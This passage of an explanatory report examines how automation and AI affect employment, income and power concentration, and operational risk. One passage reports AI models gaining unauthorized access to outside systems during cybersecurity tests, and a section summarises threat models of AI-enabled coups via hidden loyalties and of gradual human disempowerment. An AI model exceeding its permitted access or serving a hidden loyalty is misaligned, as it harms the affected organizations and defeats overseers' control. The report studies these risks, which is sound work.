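| Share of driving done by driverless trucks | Change in drivers' jobs |
|---|---|
| None | +15% |
| 10% | +3.5% |
| 13% | 0% |
| 20% | −8% |

A modest difference in adoption forecasts is enough to turn projected job growth into decline. Employment can also rise while machines replace people. In the 10 percent case, there are more drivers than today but about 257,000 fewer than there would be without driverless trucks. Freight grows in this example because people buy more goods, not because the trucks extend anyone's operating limits, so the growth doesn't count as expansion.

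Companies could also replace many drivers without dismissing any. The agency expects 237,600 openings for heavy-truck drivers a year, many of them to replace people who retire or change occupation. At the Phoenix route's ratio, the industry would have to add more than 100,000 driverless trucks a year to do the work of all those new drivers. Until then, the losses could come from companies advertising fewer jobs, as seems to have happened with young office workers.

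### When growth does not save the jobs

Radiology and trucking make it tempting to assume that rising output will always protect jobs. The formula shows how quickly this becomes harder as machines take over more of the work:

| Share of hours that machines take over | Growth in output needed to keep every job |
|---|---|
| 20% | 25% |
| 36% | 56% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |
| 95% | 1,900% |
| 100% | No growth is enough |

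Demand may stop growing long before it reaches the lower rows, as demand for cotton cloth eventually did. In an example from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, automation can lower prices and increase online shopping, so warehouses may employ more people in total even though each warehouse needs fewer workers. If online shopping stops growing while automation continues, total employment falls.

Suppose orders grow by 10 percent a year and the labor needed per order falls by 6 percent. Jobs then grow by 3.4 percent a year, or 40 percent in a decade. If orders then level off and the labor per order keeps falling at the same rate, after another decade there are 25 percent fewer jobs than at the start of the first. A forecaster who looked only at the first ten years would see automation and jobs growing together.

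Machines can also take over the steps that people still do. Film laboratories once employed people to develop film and print photographs. Digital cameras let people take far more pictures, but those pictures needed no developing and few needed printing, so US employment of photographic process workers fell from 86,300 in 2004 to 28,800 in 2014 and 9,200 in 2023. Radiologists' jobs are safer as long as the law requires a doctor's final reading and patients need someone to explain the result. Anyone who argues that expansion will save those jobs therefore also has to explain why people will keep doing these tasks.

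### Official projections

The latest official US figures are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August. The agency expects employment to grow from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. That is a rise of 3.5 percent, compared with 10.9 percent in the previous decade. AI pushes its figures in both directions:

| Group | Projected change, 2025–35 | How the agency expects AI to matter |
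|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | +34.6% | More demand for people to build and use AI tools |
| Data processing and web hosting | +25.1% | More demand for computing |
| Computer and mathematical jobs | +7.3% | More demand for digital tools and AI |
| Sales jobs | −1.4% | AI tools in selling, along with online shopping |
| Office and administrative jobs | −4.0% | Automation of office work |

Office and administrative jobs account for the largest projected loss, about 752,000. TechInformed reports projected declines of 34 percent for word processors and typists and 26 percent for data entry keyers. These occupations have long been exposed to ordinary software, so AI is not the only likely cause.

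Unlike most exposure forecasts, the agency's projections account for demand. In the 2023–33 round, its analysts expected AI to make software developers more productive, but also to lower software prices and so increase sales. They projected that the number of developers would grow by 17.9 percent, while the number of paralegals, whose work AI can speed up in similar ways, would grow by only 1.2 percent. The difference depends partly on the analysts' judgment of how much more software and legal work customers will buy.

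The agency adjusts for new technology only when there is convincing evidence of a lasting change, and it assumes that technology will change work at about its past pace. This caution worked for truck drivers. It worked less well for photographic process workers, even though the agency anticipated digital cameras and adjusted its model. It projected that their employment would fall 23.6 percent between 2004 and 2014, but it fell 67 percent. The current projections could also underestimate job losses if AI takes over office work faster than earlier software did.

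With the new projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics also began sorting occupations into four levels of AI exposure. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains that the agency combines three measures of what AI could do with two based on how people use Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. It ranks occupations against one another and groups those with similar ranks. The agency warns that the levels are not forecasts of jobs, wages or adoption and do not separate automation from augmentation.

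A forecast made from the levels would have two further problems. The three measures of what AI could do are based on the abilities of models from mid-2023 or earlier. The rankings are also relative, so no occupation would change level if AI improved equally at every occupation's tasks.

Some AI executives expect much faster change. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, although Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amodei has more recently argued that AI may also expand some kinds of work. His warning depends on assumptions about how much firms will sell as well as about what AI will be able to do. To eliminate half the jobs, AI would have to cut the entry-level labor needed for each unit sold by 50 percent if sales stayed the same, 58 percent if they rose by 20 percent, and 75 percent if they doubled.

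### What a forecaster should ask for

A forecaster can replace some of these assumptions with measurements, but needs to measure sales as well as operating hours. In an invented example, a haulage company adds driverless trucks to its fleet, and its average truck now runs 90 hours a week instead of 60. Hours per truck have risen 50 percent, but sales have risen only 30 percent, from 1,000 loads a week to 1,300, so the company needs 13 percent fewer trucks than before.

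The forecaster should therefore also ask how much output the company sold, because unsold output brings in no money to pay workers. The new apps, for example, attracted almost no users.

The forecast next needs the number of staff per unit sold, including remote supervisors, observers in the cab and contractors, whom a count of drivers would miss. The company used to need 25 people for every 100 weekly loads and now needs 20. Its weekly loads grow from 1,000 to 1,300, so its workforce grows from 250 to 260. Judging by the company's own records, automation seems to have created ten jobs.

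The company cannot supply the last figure, the number of jobs at its competitors, because that requires payroll or tax records for the whole industry, including firms that closed. Suppose 200 of the company's 300 extra loads came from rivals that still need 25 people per 100 loads. Those rivals then employ 50 fewer people. After counting the 10 workers the company added, the industry carries 100 more loads a week with 40 fewer workers.

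## What each pattern implies for concentration of income and power

The haulage company in the last example grew partly by taking 200 loads a week from its rivals. If this continues, more of the industry's income will go to one owner, and drivers will have fewer employers to choose from. Both kinds of automation can concentrate income and power, but for different reasons. Automation that extends operating limits may favor owners who are already large. Automation that replaces workers may take away people's leverage, meaning what an employer or a government loses when people refuse to cooperate.

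### The scale argument

The argument about expansion has four steps:

1. Part of the cost of automation is fixed. A company pays for maps, software and engineers whether it runs ten machines or a thousand.
2. A larger company spreads that cost over more output, so each trip or ton costs it less.
3. Automation lets one manager direct more machines, so a good manager's decisions affect more output.
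4. Customers move to the cheaper or better seller, and the owners and top managers of the largest companies end up with more of the industry's income.

Night minibuses illustrate the first two steps. With the earlier figures, a minibus takes in $20 an hour and its driving system costs $15 an hour, so running seven hours a night leaves about $12,800 a year. If maps, software and engineers cost another $300,000 a year regardless of fleet size, an operator needs at least 24 minibuses to break even. A city operator with 100 would make about $980,000 a year. A small-town operator with 10 would lose about $170,000, so it would not open a night service.

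The economist Sherwin Rosen explained the third step in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). Singing for a million listeners takes about the same effort as singing for ten, and most people would rather hear one excellent singer than several mediocre ones. When technology lets the best singers reach everyone, small differences in talent produce huge differences in income. The same may be true of managers. A better planner who raises takings by 5 percent adds about $26,000 a year at a company with 10 night minibuses and $2.6 million at one with 1,000, so the larger company can offer far more pay.

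However, a manager who can direct more machines may also need a smaller firm. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, separate how well people and AI agents do their tasks from how well they coordinate. In their worked example, the number of workers, human or AI, at which output per worker is highest is

best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1

where c measures how well the firm's members coordinate. The best size is 6 when c is 0.75, about 16 when c is 0.9, and 174 when c is 0.99. Once c passes 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker. Greater skill at the tasks raises output but does not change the best size.

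In this model, firms may shrink at first, because a manager with capable agents needs fewer colleagues. They may then suddenly become giants if agents learn to coordinate well enough. Imas and colleagues cite 2025 research in which teams of AI agents failed 41 to 87 percent of their tasks, which suggests that agents were still some way short of that level of coordination. Agents have improved since then. The model also assumes that new firms can enter until profits fall to zero, so even a giant firm would not make its owners rich. The fourth step of the scale argument therefore holds only if something keeps competitors out.

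### AI investment and firm size

The main evidence on AI and firm size comes from US public companies outside the technology sector between 2010 and 2018. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, 2024) used résumés to measure the share of each firm's employees who had AI skills. A firm whose share rose by one standard deviation more than another's had about 20 percent more growth in sales and 18 percent more in employment.

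Growing firms may simply have more money to hire AI specialists. To test this, the researchers looked at where each firm had hired graduates before 2010. When businesses began to want AI specialists a few years later, firms with old ties to universities strong in AI research could recruit them more easily. Those firms also grew faster, although they had not done so before 2010.

The gains were much larger for firms that were already large. In industries that invested one standard deviation more in AI, the biggest firm's share of sales rose by 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points more than elsewhere. The lower estimate, which controls for industry size and pay, is only weakly significant. Employment also rose in the industries that became more concentrated.

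These results support the fourth step of the scale argument but not the second. Costs at firms that invested in AI rose about as fast as sales, and sales per worker did not change, so the firms were not producing more cheaply. They grew by launching new products. Babina and colleagues think large firms gained more because they had more data to learn from, which could keep competitors out as effectively as low costs.

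The period ends four years before ChatGPT, and newer work is less clear. *AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) dated adoption by when firms installed AI products. Adopters later patented more than other firms, and the effect was not concentrated among larger firms. One possible reason for the difference is that any firm can install a product, but few can recruit specialists. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) finds that the top firms hire a rising share of the AI workers who change jobs, so competition for specialists still favors those firms.

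### Building a system or renting one

A firm that rents AI does not have to pay the whole fixed cost. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much this matters for 420 visual tasks, such as screening airport baggage. In the paper's model, a firm chooses how accurate its software should be. The cost rises steeply as accuracy approaches perfection, so the cheapest choice is often software that does part of a task and leaves the rest to a person.

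If each firm has to develop its own system, automation is worthwhile for only 10.8 percent of the pay that goes to these tasks, and most of that is partial automation. More than 99.99 percent of firms would automate nothing, because they are too small to recover the cost. If firms in the same narrow industry share a system, the figure rises to 96.7 percent. If the whole economy shares one, it reaches 99.6 percent, nearly all of it full automation. (Even then, the pay involved is less than 4 percent of all US pay, because most work does not consist of looking at things.)

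Sharing therefore removes the large firm's advantage in this model, but it also makes replacing far more human work worthwhile. The supplier of the shared system may also become the powerful firm. If a supplier rents the maps and software to minibus operators for $3,000 a year per vehicle, the small-town operator with 10 minibuses makes about $98,000 instead of losing money. A supplier without rivals could charge $12,000 and leave the operator with less than $8,000. Whether renting spreads income or only moves it to the supplier depends on competition among suppliers.

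*AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) argues that AI helps small firms. Fruits and Stout work for the International Center for Law & Economics, and their brief argues against new AI regulation. They cite a 2025 study by Cai and colleagues, which found that after ChatGPT came out, more first-time founders and founders with little money started businesses, and the new firms had smaller founding teams. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also concluded that AI can lower the size a firm needs to compete.

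Fruits and Stout accept that a few firms may continue to dominate AI model development, but they point out that 89 percent of organizations using AI use some open-source components, which anyone can use and modify. Open alternatives that are nearly as good limit what a supplier can charge.

The evidence on entry does not show how much the new firms sell. Many may find few customers, as the new apps did, and a few large firms can gain market share even as thousands of new ones enter. US antitrust law is also a limited check, because it restrains firms that merge or exclude rivals but generally allows a firm to become dominant by offering something better or cheaper.

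### The leverage argument

The argument about substitution is that workers can ask for more when their employer would lose a lot if they left or went on strike. Machines that do the same work reduce that loss, so workers receive a smaller share of the income and have less say in how the employer behaves. If governments also replace soldiers and officials with machines, fewer people could refuse an order.

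Suppose a bus company's daytime routes take in $40,000 a day and its drivers earn $20,000. A strike costs the company $20,000 a day, since it loses the fares but saves the wages. Adding a night minibus leaves that loss unchanged, although the night fares may help the company hold out a little longer. If the company instead moves 60 percent of the daytime routes to driverless vehicles, a strike by the remaining drivers costs it $8,000 a day, and the driverless routes still bring in $24,000.

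Weak bargaining power can also cost workers time, as in the occupations where AI lengthened the working day most.

### The falling labor share

In the second quarter of 2026, workers received 52.8 percent of the income of US businesses outside farming, the lowest share since records began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Their share was 66.2 percent in late 1960 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*) and 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*). The fall of about 11 points since 2000 is approximate because the 2000 figure comes from an older edition of the data.

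Similarly, a broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6 percent in the third quarter, and 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

Most of the decline in the US labor share happened too early for generative AI to be the cause. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001. Since 2010 the share has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent, so about seven or more points of the 11-point decline came before ChatGPT's release.

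Earlier automation may explain part of the change in the national labor share. Robots and power looms were both associated with a lower labor share at the firms that used them, but the national share also moves for other reasons.

The growth of large firms can also lower the labor share. David Autor and colleagues found in 2020 that the labor share fell most in US industries where sales were becoming more concentrated, according to *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026). Suppose an industry has one very productive firm with a labor share of 40 percent and many small firms with a labor share of 70 percent. If the large firm's part of the industry's income grows from 20 percent to 50 percent, the industry's labor share falls from 64 to 55 percent, even though no firm has replaced any workers. People cite a falling labor share as evidence for the leverage argument, but the scale argument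 can also explain it.

Both measures also count income before subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Computers need replacing much sooner than buildings, so a boom in data centers can lower the labor share even if owners keep no more profit. Over a few months, prices and profits affect the labor share most. It fell 0.9 points between the first and second quarters of 2026, while corporate profits rose 9 percent. Firms can hardly replace workers fast enough to explain that drop.

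The labor share is also an imperfect measure of workers' leverage. A small team of engineers at a very profitable firm may receive a tiny part of its income and still be able to stop the business by resigning.

### Automation without workers' savings

Workers also help pay for automation, because banks and pension funds invest part of workers' savings in it. Edhan and Hellman (2026) examine when the owners of machines and AI could do without this money in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*. They define "breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of machines and AI alone cover the investment needed to keep automating.

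In the invented economy below, owners save 40 percent of their income from machines and AI, and workers save 10 percent of their wages.

| | Before | After more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 97 |
| Wages | 60 | 42 |
| Income from machines and AI | 40 | 55 |
| Savings from wages | 6 | 4.2 |
| Savings from machine and AI income | 16 | 22 |
| Investment needed to continue | 20 | 21 |

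At first, the owners' savings fall 4 short, and workers' savings fill the gap. After more automation, the owners can pay for everything themselves, even though the economy produces less. Edhan and Hellman prove that this can happen because automation moves income toward people who save a larger share of it. Automation could therefore generate the savings to fund more automation even while it reduces total output.

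They also find that job losses can shrink total wages even as average pay in the remaining jobs rises. Rising average pay can therefore accompany a steep loss of income for workers as a group.

The paper is theoretical and does not estimate how close any country is to breakaway. Breakaway probably matters less for workers' power than losing the ability to strike, since savers rarely withhold their money together. The model classifies savings by type of income, not by person. A nurse whose pension fund owns shares in an AI company receives both wages and machine income, so an economy could pass breakaway while ownership is widely spread.

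Workers who own enough of the machines can make up for lost wages with dividends, which is the main objection to treating a lower labor share as a loss for most people. Norway does something similar with oil, through a public fund that invests the revenue on behalf of the whole population. But in most countries shares are distributed much less evenly than wages, and people who lose their jobs seldom own enough shares to replace the pay.

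The law determines who owns the machines. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) argues that in the extreme case where an AI agent earns money after its owner can no longer be traced, courts could apply the old rule of first possession and give the agent to whoever takes control of it. That would keep the income taxable, but it would favor people with the skill and equipment to capture AI agents.

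Shareholders and pensioners also depend on somebody to enforce their claims, so the distribution of income depends partly on who controls the state.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Facial recognition is the best-studied case of automation that extends a government's reach. A police officer can recognize perhaps a few hundred people, but in 2018 a city police department in Heilongjiang, China, ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million.

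*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news records of protests and other unrest. Local police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest, and more cameras to go with it.

Showing that the technology prevented protests is harder, because police buy it where they expect trouble. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects how common protests are and which police can't control. When the weather favored protest, unrest rose less in places where the police had already bought more facial recognition. One standard deviation more facial recognition weakened the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools had no such effect, which suggests that the police systems were the cause, rather than some general feature of richer or more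 modern cities. The evidence is moderately strong, since the estimate is statistically significant at the 5 percent level in some versions and only at the 10 percent level in others.

Facial recognition in large crowds is mostly expansion by the test used for minibuses, because no police force would have hired enough officers to identify the faces by eye. But it also replaced some officers. A year after buying the technology, police departments hired significantly fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

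In China, buying AI for political control also helped the companies that made it. Beraja and colleagues estimate that two years after winning a police contract in an area with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 49 percent more software than it otherwise would have, including products for private customers. They do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

Chinese police bought these systems without much interference from courts or voters. The results may not carry over to countries where judges and legislators can ban a use of facial recognition or require a warrant. Even in China, the government still needs officers who are willing to arrest the protesters that cameras identify.

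### People who could refuse

In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. The attempt collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that refusals like this may stop mattering. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. If AI systems can do their work, a leader can manage without most of them, provided the systems obey. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which a small group could get such systems:

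- A head of state or a company's leaders could openly deploy AI that is loyal to them personally.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI that armies and government agencies then adopt.
- A few people could have sole access to the most capable AI, and use it to plan a coup, break into computer systems or design weapons.

Nobody has yet taken power this way, so the argument rests on what future AI will be able to do. The main objections to it are the safeguards proposed alongside it. Developers could train AI to refuse to help with a coup, much as the law requires soldiers to refuse plainly illegal orders. Outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties, and several groups could share access to the most capable systems. A rule in software applies to every copy, so it could be more dependable than the consciences of thousands of soldiers, but whoever controls the software could also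 remove the rule from every copy at once.

Another objection is that a small group cannot have sole access if rival companies and countries have AI that is almost as good. Davidson and colleagues reply that the leader could quickly widen its lead if AI starts to do most AI research.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose power without a coup. Companies, governments and other institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people lose the means to pressure them. For example, a government that taxes AI companies instead of wages depends less on its citizens' goodwill. This could happen without anyone intending it, because each firm or agency may have a sensible reason for replacing people.

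In this argument, competition prevents any one owner from becoming too powerful, but it makes things worse by adding pressure to replace workers. A firm that keeps its human staff may lose customers to one that does not, and a country may fear falling behind rivals that automate.

Kulveit and colleagues may overstate how much institutions' treatment of people depends on how useful those people are. Governments pay pensions to people who no longer work or fight, and people who lose their jobs keep their votes. Norway remains a democracy even though its government gets much of its revenue from an industry that employs few people. But pensioners have relatives who still work, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil. These examples don't show what would happen if a country no longer needed most of its people.

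Both arguments also depend on AI being able to take over nearly all the work that gives people leverage. If some of it still needs humans, the people who do it may become more powerful. At the hypothetical mine, 10 people in a control room replaced 61 drivers. A strike by those 10 would stop every truck, so each of them has more leverage than a driver had. But it is also much easier for an owner or a general to win the loyalty of 10 people than of 61, or to find 10 replacements.

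## Where risks build up under each pattern

A software fault could stop the hypothetical mine's trucks as completely as a strike in its control room could. When 61 drivers drove the trucks, a mistake by one of them usually affected one truck.

Expansion puts machines into less tested conditions, often in greater numbers than anyone can watch closely. Substitution removes people who could have noticed a mistake or taken over. Breakdowns also tend to do more harm under substitution. If the night minibus fails, its passengers are back where they were before it existed, but if the morning minibuses fail after the company has let its drivers go, people can't get to work. This gap narrows as people come to rely on the new service. For example, a hospital may start planning its late shifts around the night bus.

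### How a safety margin turns into extra output

Better equipment lets an organization do the same work more safely or do more work at the old level of risk. Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, argues that organizations choose more work. He calls this the law of stretched systems, an idea from earlier researchers including Larry Hirschhorn: "every system is stretched to operate at its capacity". Woods cites a review of the 1991 Gulf War, in which armed forces took equipment designed to reduce operators' fatigue and used it to demand more of them.

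Suppose the minibus's sensors can detect obstacles 40 meters ahead at night, and the bus travels at 40 km/h. The company then buys sensors that detect them at 60 meters and raises the speed to 60 km/h to fit in more trips. The table assumes that the bus takes half a second to react and that a wet road halves its grip.

| | Stopping distance, dry | Room to spare, dry | Stopping distance, wet | Room to spare, wet |
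|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old sensors, 40 km/h | 21 m | 19 m | 36 m | 4 m |
| New sensors, 40 km/h | 21 m | 39 m | 36 m | 24 m |
| New sensors, 60 km/h | 43 m | 17 m | 78 m | None (18 m short) |

On dry roads the faster bus has almost as large a safety margin as the old one, so the company would not notice a problem until it rained.

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen explains why organizations drift toward such limits. He describes daily work as movement inside a space bounded by bankruptcy, unbearable workload and unsafe operation. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers look for easier methods to avoid overload. Both pressures move the work toward the safety boundary. People try small variations in how they do things and keep the ones that save money or effort, so an organization can drift without anyone deciding to take a risk.

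Backup protections hide the drift, because a plant with several of them can lose one without any visible effect. In 1987 a ferry capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traces the accident to decisions about the ship's equipment, passenger numbers, truck loads, schedules and docking. People in different departments made these decisions to save time or money, and none of them could see how little margin the others had left.

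Adding a safety margin may not make work safer, since people may use it up. Rasmussen cites studies in which drivers compensated for anti-lock brakes. An improvement can make work more dangerous if it leaves people less room to recover once they start losing control.

The law is worded more strongly than the evidence supports. Rasmussen drew heavily on accident investigations, which leave out organizations that stayed within safe limits. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation, but this shows only that the explanation is internally consistent. *Going Solid* (2005), a paper on patient safety, applies the law to health care, where hospitals routinely work at the limits of their capacity. The Yimin coal mine also fits the law, since most of its trucks' gain seems to have come from higher speeds. The law probably describes a strong tendency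 that regulators and managers can resist.

### Conditions outside the plan

The best public record of how driverless mining equipment goes wrong comes from Western Australia. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) reviews 53 official summaries of incidents involving driverless haul trucks between January 2010 and May 2021.

In ten of the incidents, a truck lost its grip on a wet road. One was going down a curved ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels slid. It braked, left its programmed path, braked harder, and slid into the earth bank beside the road. An initial investigation suggested that a water truck had put too much water on the ramp. The haul truck had operated as designed, although braking hard during a slide may not have been the best response. Another truck rolled onto its side, and two others hit driverless trucks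 after rain.

Lost communications caused different problems. In 2019 a reversing truck stopped when its Wi-Fi connection failed. When the connection returned, the truck's laser scanner detected a parked truck behind it. The reversing truck stayed still at first, but then backed into the parked truck. In another case, two workers went to move trucks that had lost contact with the network. When the workers switched off their own vehicles, they also switched off the virtual safety zones around those vehicles, and the trucks started moving again. One worker had to step out of the way.

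People also entered wrong information. In one case, someone incorrectly updated the boundary within which a driverless drill could move. The drill crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working. Workers who saw it called the control room, and the drill stopped about 15 meters from a crewed drill.

The most common incidents involved vehicles with human drivers. In 18 cases, such a vehicle crossed into the path of a driverless truck, and seven of these ended in a collision. In one collision, with a water cart in 2014, the mine had opened a new turning loop in the control system without marking it on the ground or telling people what it was for, and the cart's driver did not know where the truck was about to go.

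In several of these cases, every component worked as intended, and the danger came from a combination nobody had planned for, such as a normally safe speed on an overwatered ramp. The summaries can't show how often this happens because they don't give the hours the trucks ran. They also end in 2021, and newer systems may handle wet roads better.

### When every machine needs help at once

Driverless cars can handle a condition that affects one car at a time and still fail when it affects the whole fleet at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that up to 130,000 customers lost power and that Waymo robotaxis sat in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

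Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution when the service was smaller, and they worked in smaller power cuts. During a large power cut, the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, and the requests came faster than staff could answer them. The waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo told the cars to pull over, paused the service and brought the cars back to its depots in waves.

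A ratio of staff to cars that works on ordinary days can fail in an emergency. Suppose a company runs 3,000 cars in one city with 70 remote agents, the ratio Waymo reports. Each car sends 0.7 requests an hour, and each request takes an agent one minute. The agents can handle 4,200 requests an hour and get about 2,100. If the requests are independent, the hourly total will rarely differ from 2,100 by more than about 100, so the company seems to have twice the staff it needs.

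During a power cut, 3,000 cars each send two requests an hour, or 6,000 in total. The backlog grows by 1,800 an hour, so after two hours a new request waits about 51 minutes. Three thousand human drivers would have faced the same dark traffic signals, but each would have dealt with them individually.

Stopped cars can also trap one another. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school research center, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the remote system treats each car as independent.

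Shared software lets a company improve every vehicle at once. After a power cut, Waymo began updating its whole fleet with information about regional outages so that cars could cross dark intersections more decisively. A taxi company would have had to retrain its drivers one by one. But a single software error can also affect every vehicle, so a company that suspects one may have to stop them all. One mine suspended its autonomous operations after two driverless trucks collided there in heavy rain in 2019.

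### Supervisors and checkers who fall behind

Fleet-wide emergencies are rare, but supervisors can also have too many machines on an ordinary day. Mine controllers told researchers they had expected automation to make their work easier, but it had become harder. One described looking after an average of 25 trucks while also planning the trucks' work. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite observations of controllers who worked up to six hours, and sometimes a whole 12-hour shift, without a break. Managers had also given them manual reports to write, although the trucks' systems already recorded much of the data. Controllers leave because of overwork, and those who stay then have more to do.

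In 2019, at a mine in New South Wales, a trainee was supervising three semi-autonomous bulldozers from a remote station. While the trainee looked for a fault on one, another reversed into an excavator with its operator inside. The bulldozer kept driving toward its programmed position and hit the excavator several times in about 14 seconds. The operator was unhurt. The station showed video of the approaching collision, but in a small side panel that the trainee was not watching.

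The Northparkes copper mine, also in New South Wales, let its crews decide how many underground loaders one person should control. Four was possible but too tiring, so they settled on three. A company that looked only at output per controller would probably have chosen four.

Checking can fall behind in the same way when machines produce text or code, as it did at the software company where people commented on a shrinking share of code changes. In September 2026, Anthropic described a more serious case in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests should have been cut off from the internet, but an outside partner's test setup was connected by mistake.

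Anthropic first used AI to search about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. The search missed some records, and the company found a fourth incident in August, seven months after it happened. It then scanned about 481 million records, and its software picked out 9.2 million for closer review by AI. One person would need more than 400 years to read those at five minutes each. The wider scan found no further incidents of similar or worse severity.

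Anthropic believes that isolating the tests as intended would have prevented all four incidents. It also attributes the incidents to the models' tendency to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were on the real internet. The open connection had no effect until a model used it, so nobody noticed the missing barrier, much as Rasmussen describes. A physical limit on what machines can reach is more dependable than checking afterward when a company can't read most of what they do.

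### Practice, attention and suppliers

Replacing workers creates problems that good supervision ratios do not solve. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate work because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they could not automate, which are often the hardest. Operators then have to monitor a machine that rarely fails, although people are bad at watching when little happens. They also have to take over when it does fail, although they have had little practice.

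Suppose a controller works 1,800 hours a year. If a person has to take over from the machine every 100 hours, the controller gets 18 chances a year to practice. If engineers improve the machine so that this happens only every 10,000 hours, the controller gets one chance about every five and a half years, so operators need more training as the machine improves.

The problem may take years to appear. The first controllers often did the job by hand, as at the Boddington gold mine, but their successors may never have done so. In Evans, the researcher Sharon Parker compares controllers with airline pilots who lost flying skills because of automation. Airlines now make pilots spend time flying by hand and in simulators.

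Burgess-Limerick and colleagues add that losing a manual skill matters only if the operation relies on people to take over. A mine that can stop its trucks and wait for repairs may not need controllers who can drive, whereas an airplane cannot stop in the air.

Workers also notice things that are not in their job descriptions. A truck driver feels a slippery road, while a controller depends on someone in the pit to report it. People supervising underground loaders remotely have let them drive over rough ground at speeds that cause extra repairs. Woods calls the belief that a machine can replace a person without changing anything else the "substitution myth". The remaining workers' jobs change too, and they may have to watch for problems their former colleagues would have caught.

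Workers near automated equipment can also trust it too much. In one Australian incident, the driver of a light vehicle failed to give way to a driverless truck and passed less than 10 meters from it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think the driver probably relied on the truck to stop, which it might not have been able to do on a wet road.

A company that has replaced its workers also depends more on its supplier. Australian mines spend a lot of time testing software updates, partly because manufacturers give them limited information about the changes. If a bus company runs 40 driverless vehicles and keeps ten drivers, a faulty update from its supplier could cut its service to a quarter, or less if the vehicles have no steering wheels. If every bus company in town rents the same software, switching companies won't help passengers.

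### One pilot asleep

Flying with fewer pilots is a good test of substitution because airlines have rules that describe what the second pilot does. Long-haul flights often carry extra pilots so that the crew can sleep in turns. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, which could let airlines use fewer pilots for the same flights.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether this would be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed people in the industry, surveyed pilots and ran simulator experiments in which one pilot was away from the controls for up to 150 minutes. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, brought the results together and identified several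 problems:

- Pilots check each other's decisions. In one simulated flight, the pilot flying alone chose an unsuitable airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned.
- A pilot can notice that a colleague is ill, in about 90 seconds on average in one simulation. The sensors the researchers examined were less accurate, especially when a pilot was only partly incapacitated.
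- A person who has just woken up may think poorly for up to 35 minutes. The experiments required a 15-minute wait before the returning pilot took part in decisions, but most participants found this hard to follow.
- Healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours, but a pilot flying alone would have to stay belted in for the whole period.

At 900 km/h, an airplane covers about 525 kilometers in 35 minutes, so automation might have to fly it a long way before the second pilot was fully alert.

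Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety, which does not prove that the flights would be more dangerous. The simulator experiments had few participants and did not find that grogginess made crews perform worse. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to support the lone pilot, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would work. This is another drawback of depending on suppliers, who may know the most about a machine's safety and also want to sell it.

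The report gives its contractors' views, but EASA also wants more research and new cockpit technology before it recommends single-pilot flying, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025). IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, argues that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot. Its members' jobs are at stake, but the researchers' findings on cross-checking support part of its argument.

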